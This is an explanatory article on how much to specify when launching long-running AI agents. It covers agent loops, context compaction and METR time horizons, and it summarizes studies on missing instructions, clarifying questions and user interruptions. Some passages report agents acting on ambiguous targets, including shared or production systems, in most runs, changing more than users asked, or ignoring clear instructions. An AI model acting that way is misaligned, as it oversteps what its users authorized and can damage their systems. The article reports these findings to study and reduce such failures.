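# Briefing long-running AI agents: what to specify at launch, when to correct a run, and when to start again

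## How a long agent run works and when instructions can enter it

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task. The tools can be database queries, a web browser, a command line or anything else software can operate. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent takes on a whole job, such as finding a fault in a program or writing a report, and may work on it for hours while the person who asked for it does something else.

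Before a long run, the user has to decide how much to explain in the *brief*, the instructions given to the agent at launch. The brief can be one line or several pages. The agent must find, guess or do without anything it leaves out, unless the user supplies it later. How much an omission matters depends a good deal on how the run works.

### One run, step by step

For example, a sales director might ask an agent for a five-page report on third-quarter sales by region and then go to lunch. The director's request lists the three systems that hold the figures: a customer database where salespeople record signed deals, a billing system that issues the invoices, and a shared spreadsheet where someone in finance logs refunds.

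The model itself only takes in text and produces text. Everything else falls to the *harness*, the software around the model that runs its tools, holds its context and passes on messages. Between them the work goes like this:

1. The harness assembles a text out of its own standing instructions, a description of each tool and the director's brief, and sends it to the model.
2. The model produces a request to use a tool, say a query for all invoices dated from 1 July to 30 September.
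3. The harness runs the query and adds the result to the text.
4. The model takes in the whole text again, now longer by several thousand invoice lines, and produces its next request, this time for the refunds.
5. The cycle repeats, perhaps hundreds of times, as the agent converts currencies, assigns customers to regions, draws charts and drafts pages.
6. Eventually the model produces a message with no tool request in it, normally to report that the work is done. The harness stops the loop and hands control back to the director.

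A *turn* is the work an agent does between one user message and its next stop. A *run* lasts from launch until the agent finishes, stops or someone stops it, so one run may contain many turns. A turn can end before the job is finished. *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide by the AI company Anthropic to one of its 2026 models, warns that deep into a long session the model occasionally ends a turn by describing its next step instead of taking it. Replying "continue" restarts the work, but a user who was away when the turn ended will return to an unfinished job.

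The loop doesn't require the agent to consult anyone about a doubtful choice. Suppose the customer database shows quarterly sales of €4.1 million and the billing system shows €3.6 million, because the first counts a deal when the customer signs and the second when the invoice goes out. The agent can ask which figure the director wants, in which case work may stop until somebody answers, or it can pick one and carry on.

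### Three moments for giving information

Before launch, the user can put anything into the brief, because the agent hasn't done any work that it could contradict. The director can add "Count sales by invoice date" in one line.

A message sent during the run can affect the agent only after the harness adds it to the model's input. Some harnesses add it between two actions (*steering*), and others hold it until the turn ends (*queueing*). The user can also interrupt the agent. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, pressing Escape stops the agent mid-action and keeps the history so that the user can redirect it, according to Anthropic's documentation.

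All of this assumes that somebody is available to respond during the run. The Fable 5 guide advises developers to have their harnesses check on long runs at intervals, for example with scheduled jobs. For unattended work, it also offers a standing instruction to tell the model that the user is not watching and cannot answer questions, and that it should go ahead with reversible steps that follow from the request. With this instruction, the agent would settle the invoice question itself, since the director can always ask for a new version of a report. Someone could still supply information during the run, but in practice nobody does.

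After the agent stops, the user can reply in the same session, return to an earlier point in it, or start a new run from a better brief. The director has the most information at this stage, because the report shows which total the agent chose. The director may also learn only then that the two systems disagree, and nobody could have put some facts like this in the brief. But the correction comes after the agent has based every table on the other total.

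### Why early choices weigh so much

Long jobs differ in how much their parts depend on one another. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the AI evaluation nonprofit METR keeps its measurements, treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand workers could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only in light of earlier attempts.

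An error in the first sort of work affects one answer among a thousand, while an error in the second sort spreads to later steps. The sales report is mostly of the second sort. The date rule determines the regional totals, the totals determine which regions the report describes as growing, and the commentary then explains the growth. If the director corrects the rule after ten minutes, the agent repeats a query. After three hours, it has to find and redo everything that followed from the query, including a sentence on page four that explains a dip in Spain the corrected figures don't show.

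### What a long history does to the model

The *context window* is all the text the model can take into account at one time. It holds the harness's standing instructions, the brief, every later message, every tool request with its result, and every file the agent has opened. Claude Code's window holds one million tokens, according to Anthropic's April 2026 guide *Using Claude Code*. A token is a word or part of one. Tool results use up the window quickly. Four thousand invoice lines at 40 tokens each take 160,000 tokens, while the director's brief before them takes perhaps 60.

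Models tend to do worse as the context window fills, well before it is full. The guide uses the common name for this, "context rot", and attributes it to attention spreading over more tokens and to old, irrelevant material distracting the model from the task. Anthropic's own pages differ somewhat on how serious the effect is. The guide calls it slight, while the Claude Code documentation bases most of its advice on it and warns that the model may start "forgetting" earlier instructions when the window is nearly full. The Fable 5 guide says that model retains instructions well across long tasks. The decline is probably real, since developers have little reason to invent a weakness in their own product, but none of the three pages gives a figure for it, so its size for any particular model is a guess.

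A session cannot continue past a full context window, so as it approaches that limit, the harness has the model summarize the history and continue from the summary. This is called *compaction*, and it loses detail by design. The model must choose what to keep without information about what the user will want next. In Anthropic's example, a long debugging session ends in an automatic compaction, and the user then asks for a fix to "that other warning" from earlier. The summary may have left out the warning because it had little to do with the debugging. Compaction also happens when the history is longest, which, according to the guide, is when context rot has weakened the model most.

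Something similar could easily happen to the sales report. Early on, the agent mentions two invoices from a Dutch customer that look like duplicates. It then works on exchange rates for a long time, the context window fills, and the summary covers exchange rates. When the director writes "leave out those duplicates", the context may no longer include any mention of the invoices. Claude Code users can reduce this risk with a standing instruction about what every summary must preserve, but they have to foresee what will matter.

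### How long agents can now work

The best-known figures for this come from METR, which times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time the task takes a human. The agent's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, measured in human working time rather than the agent's running time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

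The same paper put the horizon of o3, then one of the leading models, at around 110 minutes. Growth has sped up since. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) estimated that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, which works out to a doubling about every three and a half months. By May, METR was warning on its measurements page that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds tasks that should take people far longer, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

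All of these are hours of *human* work. According to METR, an agent that succeeds at a task typically takes a fraction of the human's time, but METR does not publish running times because they vary too much with provider and setup. An agent five times as fast as a person would finish a 16-hour task in a little over three hours. Developers do describe running times, though vaguely. Anthropic's Fable 5 guide describes single requests that run for many minutes and autonomous runs that last for hours, or in some cases several days.

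The horizon figures are also rough, and the trend is more reliable than any single figure. In its January note, METR gives an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. However, a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

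A job shorter than a model's horizon can still be unsafe to hand over. Half of the attempts at tasks as long as the horizon fail, and the failures are concentrated in certain tasks. METR looked at how an agent built on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent always succeeded on roughly a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again without changing anything is useless for a task it always fails.

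METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can check. The human testers generally get the same instructions as the agents. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours with little or no background. The measurement therefore starts after somebody has done the briefing. As of January 2026, none of the tasks involved a back-and-forth with a human, so the agent also gets no help from a person along the way. The director's request, by contrast, depends on background that an analyst who has been with the company for years would already have, such as which date rule the board expects.

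Figures from ordinary work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed real research tasks inside the company. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

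In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 commentary, Naam uses such data to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for faulty tools and for ambiguous or impossible tasks set by researchers, so on this account poor briefs explain only part of the gap.

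Some of the rest probably comes from judgment. METR's update included tasks without a clear right answer. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Deciding what to tell a board about a weak quarter seems more like that task than like a coding problem that a test can check.

### A certain cost against a probable one

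A fuller brief always takes more time to write, but it only reduces the chance of having to intervene later, and that chance may already have been small. Suppose adding a fact to the brief takes *c* minutes and lowers the probability of an intervention by *p*, and an intervention takes *k* minutes of reading, correcting and checking again. The fact is worth adding when *c* < *p* × *k*.

Finding out which date rule the board uses might take the director five minutes, while fixing a finished report built on the wrong one might take an hour. Checking first saves time on average if it lowers the risk of that mistake by more than one in twelve. It almost certainly does when the two systems differ by half a million euros. Spending five minutes looking up the exact shade of blue for the charts would not save time, even if the agent were sure to get it wrong, because changing it afterwards takes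 two minutes.

Better models should lower *p*, since they fill more gaps correctly by themselves, but this does not necessarily make briefs less important. METR cautions that an agent which needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, each of which takes more human labour to fix, so *k* may rise while *p* falls. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation says that time is better spent writing a precise specification than watching the agent carry it out, though it allows for vague requests when the user is exploring and has room to change course. This advice reflects a developer's experience with its own product and comes without figures. Whether it holds in general depends on how often a missing fact leads to a failure or an intervention.

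## How gaps in a brief lead to failure or intervention

When an agent needs a fact that the brief doesn't contain, it can infer the fact from something it has access to, ask the user, or guess. Suppose the sales director forgets to mention the spreadsheet where finance logs refunds. The agent may find it by searching the shared drive, in which case the omission adds only a few queries. But if the board's preference on the date rule was never written down, the agent has to ask or guess.

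Guesses are hard to spot because they usually look reasonable. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred details in research questions and gave both versions to three agents that search the web and write long reports. Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing the gaps. Their searches used fewer of the user's words and more terms that appeared in neither the question nor the documents they had found, so they were probably filling the gaps with whatever was typical in their training data. The reports then covered less of what the user wanted. Two of the three agents cite their sources, and their citations supported the claims about as well as with the full questions. A director could therefore check every figure in such a report against its source without discovering that the report answers a different question from the one they meant to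 ask.

When the agents noticed a gap, they usually stated an assumption and carried on, but the reports still lost quality. In three of the four conditions, runs with a stated assumption lost more quality than runs where the agent noticed nothing, perhaps because agents tend to notice only the bigger gaps. Stating the assumption at least helps the reader locate the mistake.

After an agent guesses, it builds on the guess, as it would with the wrong date rule, and each step adds text to the history that agrees with the guess. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review of the literature on leaving most programming to an agent, describes "context momentum", in which early prompts and their results set a project on a course that is hard to change later in the session. The review shows that developers report such problems but does not establish how often they occur. How long a correction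 stays useful also depends on which fact is missing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that answers about the goal lose nearly all their value after the first tenth of a run, while answers about inputs keep some value until about halfway.

### Four kinds of missing information

The most detailed experiment on omissions comes from Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. *LHAW* (Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows), by Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), examined how agents failed at 33 office tasks and sorted the missing information that caused problems into four kinds.

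| Kind | What the agent doesn't know | Example from LHAW | Example from the sales report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary", with no reader or length | Whether to explain the changes or only show them |
| Constraint | The rules, limits or methods to apply | "List top customers", with no measure of "top" | Whether to count by signing date or invoice date |
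| Input | Which data, file or system to use | "Use the latest dataset", with no location | Where finance logs refunds |
| Context | The background needed to understand the request | "Send the report to the team", with no team named | Which countries the company calls "Southern Europe" |

The categories overlap. The date rule is a constraint if the director thinks of it as a method, but it could equally be context, which in LHAW includes an organization's business rules. The results for each kind of gap therefore depend partly on how someone labelled the gaps.

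### How LHAW tested omissions

Pu and colleagues started with tasks from three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests whether agents can use a variety of connected software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software firm, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real code. The researchers kept only tasks on which agents could succeed, or at least make good progress, with the full instructions. If they had included other tasks, a failure might only have meant that the task was too hard.

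A language model then marked the pieces of information in each prompt and wrote versions with one or two of them deleted. In one original prompt, for example, the agent's task was to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates, and put them in a spreadsheet. The shortened version still named both files and the spreadsheet's columns, but omitted what to calculate.

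Agents attempted each variant several times, and Pu and colleagues classified it by how the attempts ended:

- **Outcome-critical:** every attempt failed.
- **Divergent:** at least one attempt succeeded, but the attempts ended in different states.
- **Benign:** every attempt reached the same successful result, so the agent could fill the gap reliably.

Deleting a detail from a prompt sometimes creates a different task. If "users aged 18 to 34" becomes "all users", an agent can follow the prompt exactly and still fail the original test. The researchers removed such cases, leaving 285 variants, with 100 each from MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro and 85 from TheAgentCompany.

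This procedure is better than asking people which prompts seem vague. The payroll prompt, for example, looks badly incomplete, but an agent that sees a "Total Earnings" column may well work out what to do.

### Scoring a fact before launch

To decide which pieces were worth deleting, Pu and colleagues had the language model estimate two things about each one. *Criticality* is 1 if a wrong value would make the task fail, 0.5 if it would make the result worse, and 0 if the difference would be cosmetic. *Guessability* is 0 if the agent can't recover the fact without being told, 0.5 if it might discover it, and 1 if the fact is obvious. The two give a priority score:

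priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

For three facts that the sales director might leave out, the scores could be:

| Fact | Criticality | Guessability | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board counts sales by invoice date | 1 | 0 | 1 × (1 − 0) = 1 |
| The location of the refunds spreadsheet | 1 | 0.5 | 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 |
| The exact shade of blue for the charts | 0 | 0 | 0 × (1 − 0) = 0 |

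An omission does much damage only if the missing detail is hard for the agent to find out and a wrong guess matters a lot. If a brief doesn't specify a shade of blue, for example, the agent has no way of finding out the right one, but nobody will mind the wrong one.

The score is a rough version of *p* × *k* from the previous section's rule, using guessability for the chance of a problem and criticality for its severity. It leaves out *c*, the time it takes to write the fact down. The director should include the spreadsheet's location despite its middling score, because pasting a link takes five seconds.

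How critical a missing detail is also depends on who judges the result. LHAW's instructions to the scoring model give the output file's name as a typical example of a fact the agent must be told, because a wrong name makes the task fail. That makes sense for an automatic grader that looks for one particular file, but the director would open the report whatever it was called.

### What one or two missing facts cost

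The table shows the percentage of MCP-Atlas tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts. All five models date from late 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. "With questions" means that the agent could question a simulated user, a language model that had the original prompt.

| Model | Full prompt | One piece removed | One removed, with questions | Two pieces removed | Two removed, with questions |
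|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 44.7 | 76.3 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 52.6 | 63.2 | 38.7 | 66.1 |

When Opus 4.5 could not ask questions, its score fell from 100% to 60.5% with one piece of information missing and to 38.7% with two. Asking questions recovered 13.2 points with one piece missing and 41.9 with two. Opus 4.5 therefore scored about seven points higher with two gaps than with one when it could ask, which seems odd. Pu and colleagues suggest that the user had more to contribute when there were two gaps. The percentages also imply that the two groups contained different variants, 38 with one deletion and 62 with two, so the seven-point difference may not mean much.

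These figures overstate the harm done by an ordinary omission. The researchers made half of the MCP-Atlas variants outcome-critical, and most of the drop in success came from those. Opus 4.5 solved 14% of them without asking questions and 70% with questions. It solved 90% of the benign variants without asking anything. The 100% baselines also partly reflect selection, since the researchers kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had each solved at least once in three attempts. Some of those successes were presumably lucky, so a second round with the full prompts would probably have scored below 100% too. On the other hand, most users launch a run once, not three times, and a single attempt would succeed less often than these figures suggest.

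The effect of leaving details out of a prompt varies a lot between kinds of work. Averaged over the models tested, success on SWE-Bench Pro fell from 91% to 73%, then rose to 79% when agents could ask questions. A code repository contains a lot of information about what the code should do, so an agent can often recover what the prompt omits. On TheAgentCompany, success fell from 66% to 30% and rose only to 37% with questions. Those tasks were hard for the models even with full instructions, and an answer about a missing filename doesn't help an agent that goes wrong somewhere else.

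The kind of missing information also mattered, but the pattern differed between tasks. In code repair, gaps in the goal did the most harm. Sonnet 4.5 solved 64.3% of variants with part of the goal missing and 91.3% of those with an input missing, perhaps because an agent can search for a file but not for what the user wants. On MCP-Atlas, gaps in goals, constraints and inputs were about equally harmful. Missing context seemed to matter little there, but judging from the percentages there were only a dozen such variants, far too few to conclude that context is unimportant.

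### Why a vague phrase can be worse than silence

Pu and colleagues also compared deleting information from a prompt with replacing it with vague language. In one task from TheAgentCompany, the original prompt asked for header cells in sky blue and gave the colour code. One version left out the colour, and another asked for "a specific shade of blue". Across 233 candidate variants, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6% when the information was deleted and 19.2% when vague language replaced it.

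This is surprising, since "a specific shade of blue" contains more information than nothing. The researchers' explanation is that a vague phrase encourages a confident wrong assumption, while an omission may lead the agent to notice the gap and ask. For example, "Use the latest figures" seems complete, so an agent that finds a file named "Q3_latest" can use it and move on, even if finance replaced that file last week. Without the phrase, the agent has to look for a source and may discover that there are two.

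A larger experiment with newer models, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. It tested five models from 2026, including two versions of GPT-5.6, on 48 tasks with complete, ambiguous and incomplete instructions, for a total of 20,160 runs. Success averaged 76.5% with complete instructions, 25.0% with an ambiguous goal and 12.5% with a missing goal. Leaving out constraints or context (which in AM-Bench includes inputs) was also worse than stating them ambiguously.

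The two results may be compatible, because nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench, so an agent that stopped to ask about a missing goal failed to finish. Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have achieved by replacing each run that contained a question with the average result for the same task with complete instructions. On this estimate, missing goals did better than ambiguous ones (36.6% against 31.6%), but missing context and constraints still did worse than ambiguous ones. So a rough indication is probably better than none when nobody will be available to answer questions. If somebody will be available, a vague phrase can keep the agent from noticing a gap it should ask about.

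Agents are more likely to ask for clarification when they can see the possible answers. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 69 kinds of software maintenance, such as deleting old branches of a codebase or restarting a service. Agents asked more often when the prompt was unclear about which object to change, since they could see the candidates and ask which one the user meant. Vagueness about what the user wanted done did not consistently make them ask more.

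Even so, when the target was least certain, the five combinations of model and harness acted in 36% to 81% of runs. When they acted, they did the right thing and nothing more in 8.6% of runs, compared with 67.9% when the prompt named the target exactly. They were also no more careful when a mistake would have been worse, acting in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared or production systems. Ji and colleagues used mostly small models and switched off all requests for confirmation, so the rates are weak evidence of how a supervised agent with a stronger model would behave. But a long unattended run is much closer to those conditions than to supervised work.

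### Rules that nobody stated

Missing constraints are the hardest gaps to notice afterwards. In AM-Bench, agents without a clear goal often failed to finish, and agents without clear context used on average 66,600 more tokens than with complete instructions, perhaps because they had to compare possible sources. A user can notice both problems by checking the result or the bill. When the prompt omitted a constraint, agents finished 77.5% of runs, slightly more than with complete instructions, but they complied with all the rules in only 4.7% of runs, none of which they finished.

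This is partly built into the test, which holds agents to rules that nobody told them, such as a ban on opening certain protected files, and an agent can't follow a rule it can't discover. But the agents also rarely asked about permissions, and Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions they did ask would have raised success by only about three points. If the sales director's company forbids naming customers in board papers and nobody tells the agent, it will probably name them, and the report will still look finished.

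Using a better model doesn't reliably make up for gaps in a brief. Of the five models tested, the two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with complete instructions but the lowest averages when information was ambiguous or missing. Results for the same model also varied with its harness. For both reasons, a high benchmark score on well-specified tasks is a poor guide to how an agent will handle an incomplete brief.

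### How much questions help, and what they cost

Questions take up the user's time, so Pu and colleagues divided the improvement in success by the number of questions the agents asked. On MCP-Atlas, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both gained 32 percentage points when they could ask questions. Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions over 300 runs and gained about 0.17 points per question. GPT-5.2 asked in almost every run, often more than once, and gained only 0.07 points per question, which works out to nearly 500 questions.

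An agent can gain a lot per question and still ask too few questions. Gemini 3 Pro had the study's highest gain per question, 0.24, on TheAgentCompany, but it asked in just 18% of runs and improved by less than five points overall. In code repair, GPT-5.2 asked many questions and gained 22 points, which took it past its original baseline, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

What the agent knows about the user's availability also changes how often it asks. With Sonnet 4.5, the researchers compared a user who was sitting in the session and waiting for questions with a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. They measured the share of intermediate checks that the agent passed:

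| What the prompt told the agent about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in checks passed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 186 | 23.3 |
| Waiting in the session | 266 | 25.6 |
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 |

Compared with the original wording, asking 80 more questions raised performance by 2.3 points, while asking 62 fewer lowered it by 6.6. The first questions were evidently the most useful. An instruction not to disturb the user therefore reduces performance, though by less than a ban on questions would.

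Agents in ordinary use may ask fewer questions than these did, because Pu and colleagues strongly hinted that questions were needed. They told the agents that the task might be missing critical information and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers. The simulated user also replied at once with the exact missing value, while a real director might answer two hours later or misremember. A language model that reviewed the agents' questions found faults of wording or form in 97% of the GPT-5.2 runs with questions, most commonly several questions bundled into one, though training may improve this. In runs that failed despite a question, agents had more often asked about the wrong thing or asked too little.

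### Why users and agents stop real runs

Experiments with deleted sentences show what gaps can do, but users don't delete sentences at random. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides data from ordinary use of Claude Code. The company took 500,000 interruptions by users and 500,000 completed turns, and had its model Claude group the reasons why work stopped. The most common were:

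| Why users interrupted | Share | Why the agent stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
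| To change requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

A better brief would not prevent all of the interruptions in the 32%. The category combines missing context with corrections, and a correction may concern something that the brief stated clearly and the agent got wrong. Some of the missing context also couldn't have been foreseen. The director in the previous section, for example, didn't know that the two sales systems disagreed until the report showed it. Interruptions caused by changed requirements are more clearly unpreventable, since a brief can't include a decision that the user hasn't made yet, but they account for just 5%.

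Vague requests and missing credentials together account for a quarter of the agent's own reasons for stopping, and users could probably have dealt with many of these at launch. Stops to offer a choice between approaches are harder to judge, because some reflect a preference the user could have stated, while others arise only after the agent has examined the problem.

People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. The higher rate doesn't mean that experienced users write worse briefs, because new users more often approve each action in advance and so have less reason to interrupt. The share of sessions with full automatic approval rises from about 20% among newer users to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users may also take on harder work.

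Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The model, the product and the employees' habits may all have changed over those months. The company doesn't separate their effects, so these figures don't show whether briefs improved.

The study has other limits. Claude assigned the reasons, and privacy rules prevented staff from reading the underlying conversations to check them. Anthropic also didn't relate interruptions to what the original briefs contained. Most of the data concerns short exchanges, where a one-line brief can be enough because the user is watching the agent. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only about one in a thousand lasted longer than around 45 minutes.

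Users also do most of their correcting after the agent has stopped, rather than by interrupting it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users, but in another 45.7% they pushed back on the agent's output with a correction, a rejection or a report that something didn't work. The researchers also found that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification, while Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks more often than users interrupt it. A difference between products can't easily explain this, since about 69% of the SWE-chat data comes from Claude Code, but the two teams may define a question differently.

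*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that developers stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked for. A misunderstanding doesn't prove that the instructions were at fault. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. The agent had misread the developer's intent in 27% of them, and the prompt had left an important gap in 44% of those misreadings. For example, one agent took "pagination" to mean infinite scrolling when the developer wanted numbered pages.

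Tang and colleagues attribute 15% of all episodes to an underspecified instruction and 36% to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received. Another 27% had no cause that could be identified from the logs. A language model assigned these labels too, and it matched human experts on the cause only 72% of the time, so the exact shares are uncertain. But the gap between 15% and 36% is large, and adding facts to the brief would not have prevented the failures in the larger group.

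## Which information must come at launch and which can wait

A user who leaves a fact out of the brief can often supply it while the agent works. A late fact is sometimes as useful as an early one, but it can also arrive after the agent has based its work on a wrong guess. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers measured the difference by giving agents the same fact at different points in the same tasks.

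### How the timing experiment worked

The researchers took 84 of LHAW's task variants, each lacking part of the goal, constraints, inputs or context. Of these, 36 came from MCP-Atlas, 30 from TheAgentCompany and 18 from SWE-Bench Pro. Agents attempted each variant under seven conditions: with the full prompt, with the shortened prompt alone, and with the shortened prompt plus a message that supplied the missing fact after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the run. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash worked on all three benchmarks, and DeepSeek V3.2 on MCP-Atlas only. All four models date from late 2025. Each made three attempts per variant under each condition, for a total of 6,048 runs.

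The messages read like afterthoughts, for example "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents could not ask questions, so they got the fact only when the researchers chose to send it.

Each percentage is a share of the average number of actions the same model had needed with the full prompt. If that average was 20, the 10% message came after the second action and the 90% message after the eighteenth. Some tasks were too short for this to work well. If the average was six, the 10% and 30% messages both came after the first action.

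The measure of success is *pass@3*, the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds. A pass@3 of 0.78 could mean that the agent always solves 78% of the tasks and never the rest, or that it solves each task on 40% of attempts, since 1 − 0.6³ is about 0.78.

### Why a late fact should be worth less

Gulati and colleagues started from a simple model of what happens when an agent proceeds without a fact:

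VOI(*t*) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*))

VOI stands for the value of information, which here means how much the fact raises the chance of success if it arrives at time *t*. *C*(*t*) is the agent's commitment by then, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose the sales report takes 100 actions, and knowing the date rule from the start raises the chance of an acceptable report from 40% to 80%. VOI(0) is then 40 percentage points. If 20 of the first 30 actions depend on the date rule, the agent has committed 20% of the run, and the rule is worth at most 40 × 0.8 = 32 points at action 30. If 55 actions depend on it by action 70, the rule is worth at most 40 × 0.45 = 18 points.

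This example treats *C* as a share of the whole run. The paper literally defines it as a share of the actions so far, which would make it 20/30 at action 30 and leave only 13 points. The researchers presumably didn't mean that, because if the first action depended on the date rule, *C* would be 1/1 and the fact would already be worthless with 99 actions to go.

The bound also assumes that an agent can't undo its actions. It can't unsend an email to the board, but if it has added up invoices by the wrong date, it can add them up again, and the report may be just as good, only later. For such work, a late fact can be worth more than the formula allows.

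The researchers used the model to predict that facts about the goal and context would lose value quickly as the run went on, because nearly every later action depends on them. Inputs would lose value more gradually, since they affect only the steps that use the data. The effect of delaying constraints was harder to predict, because a rule that arrives late may conflict with finished work.

### What the agents achieved

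The table gives pass@3 for each kind of missing information. *n* is the number of combinations of task variant and model behind each row.

| Benchmark and missing fact | Full prompt | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 18 |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 23 |
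| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 28 |
| MCP-Atlas, context | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 5 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 65 |
| TheAgentCompany, constraint | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 15 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 50 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 21 |
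| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 31 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 24 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, context | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 12 |

The paper's most striking result is in the first row. On MCP-Atlas, supplying a missing goal at 10% of the run raised the success rate almost to that of the full prompt. Supplying it at 30% added only ten points, and by 70% it made no difference. In one task, the user wanted an export "in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis". Without more detail, the models produced JSON, a format for programs. When they learned at 10% that the user wanted CSV, they produced that instead. By 50%, two of the three models had built their work around JSON and had to discard three to five actions. By 90%, all three had finished in the wrong format.

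In code repair, by contrast, goal information was still useful late in a run. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through succeeded at a rate of 0.71, compared with 0.46 if they never learned it. This gain is about two thirds of the benefit of the full prompt, perhaps because an agent can usually rewrite code it has just written. On TheAgentCompany, agents succeeded so rarely even with full prompts that the timing of goal information made no visible difference. The claim that goal information loses nearly all its value after the first tenth of a run is therefore a finding about MCP-Atlas, where runs took 6 to 20 actions.

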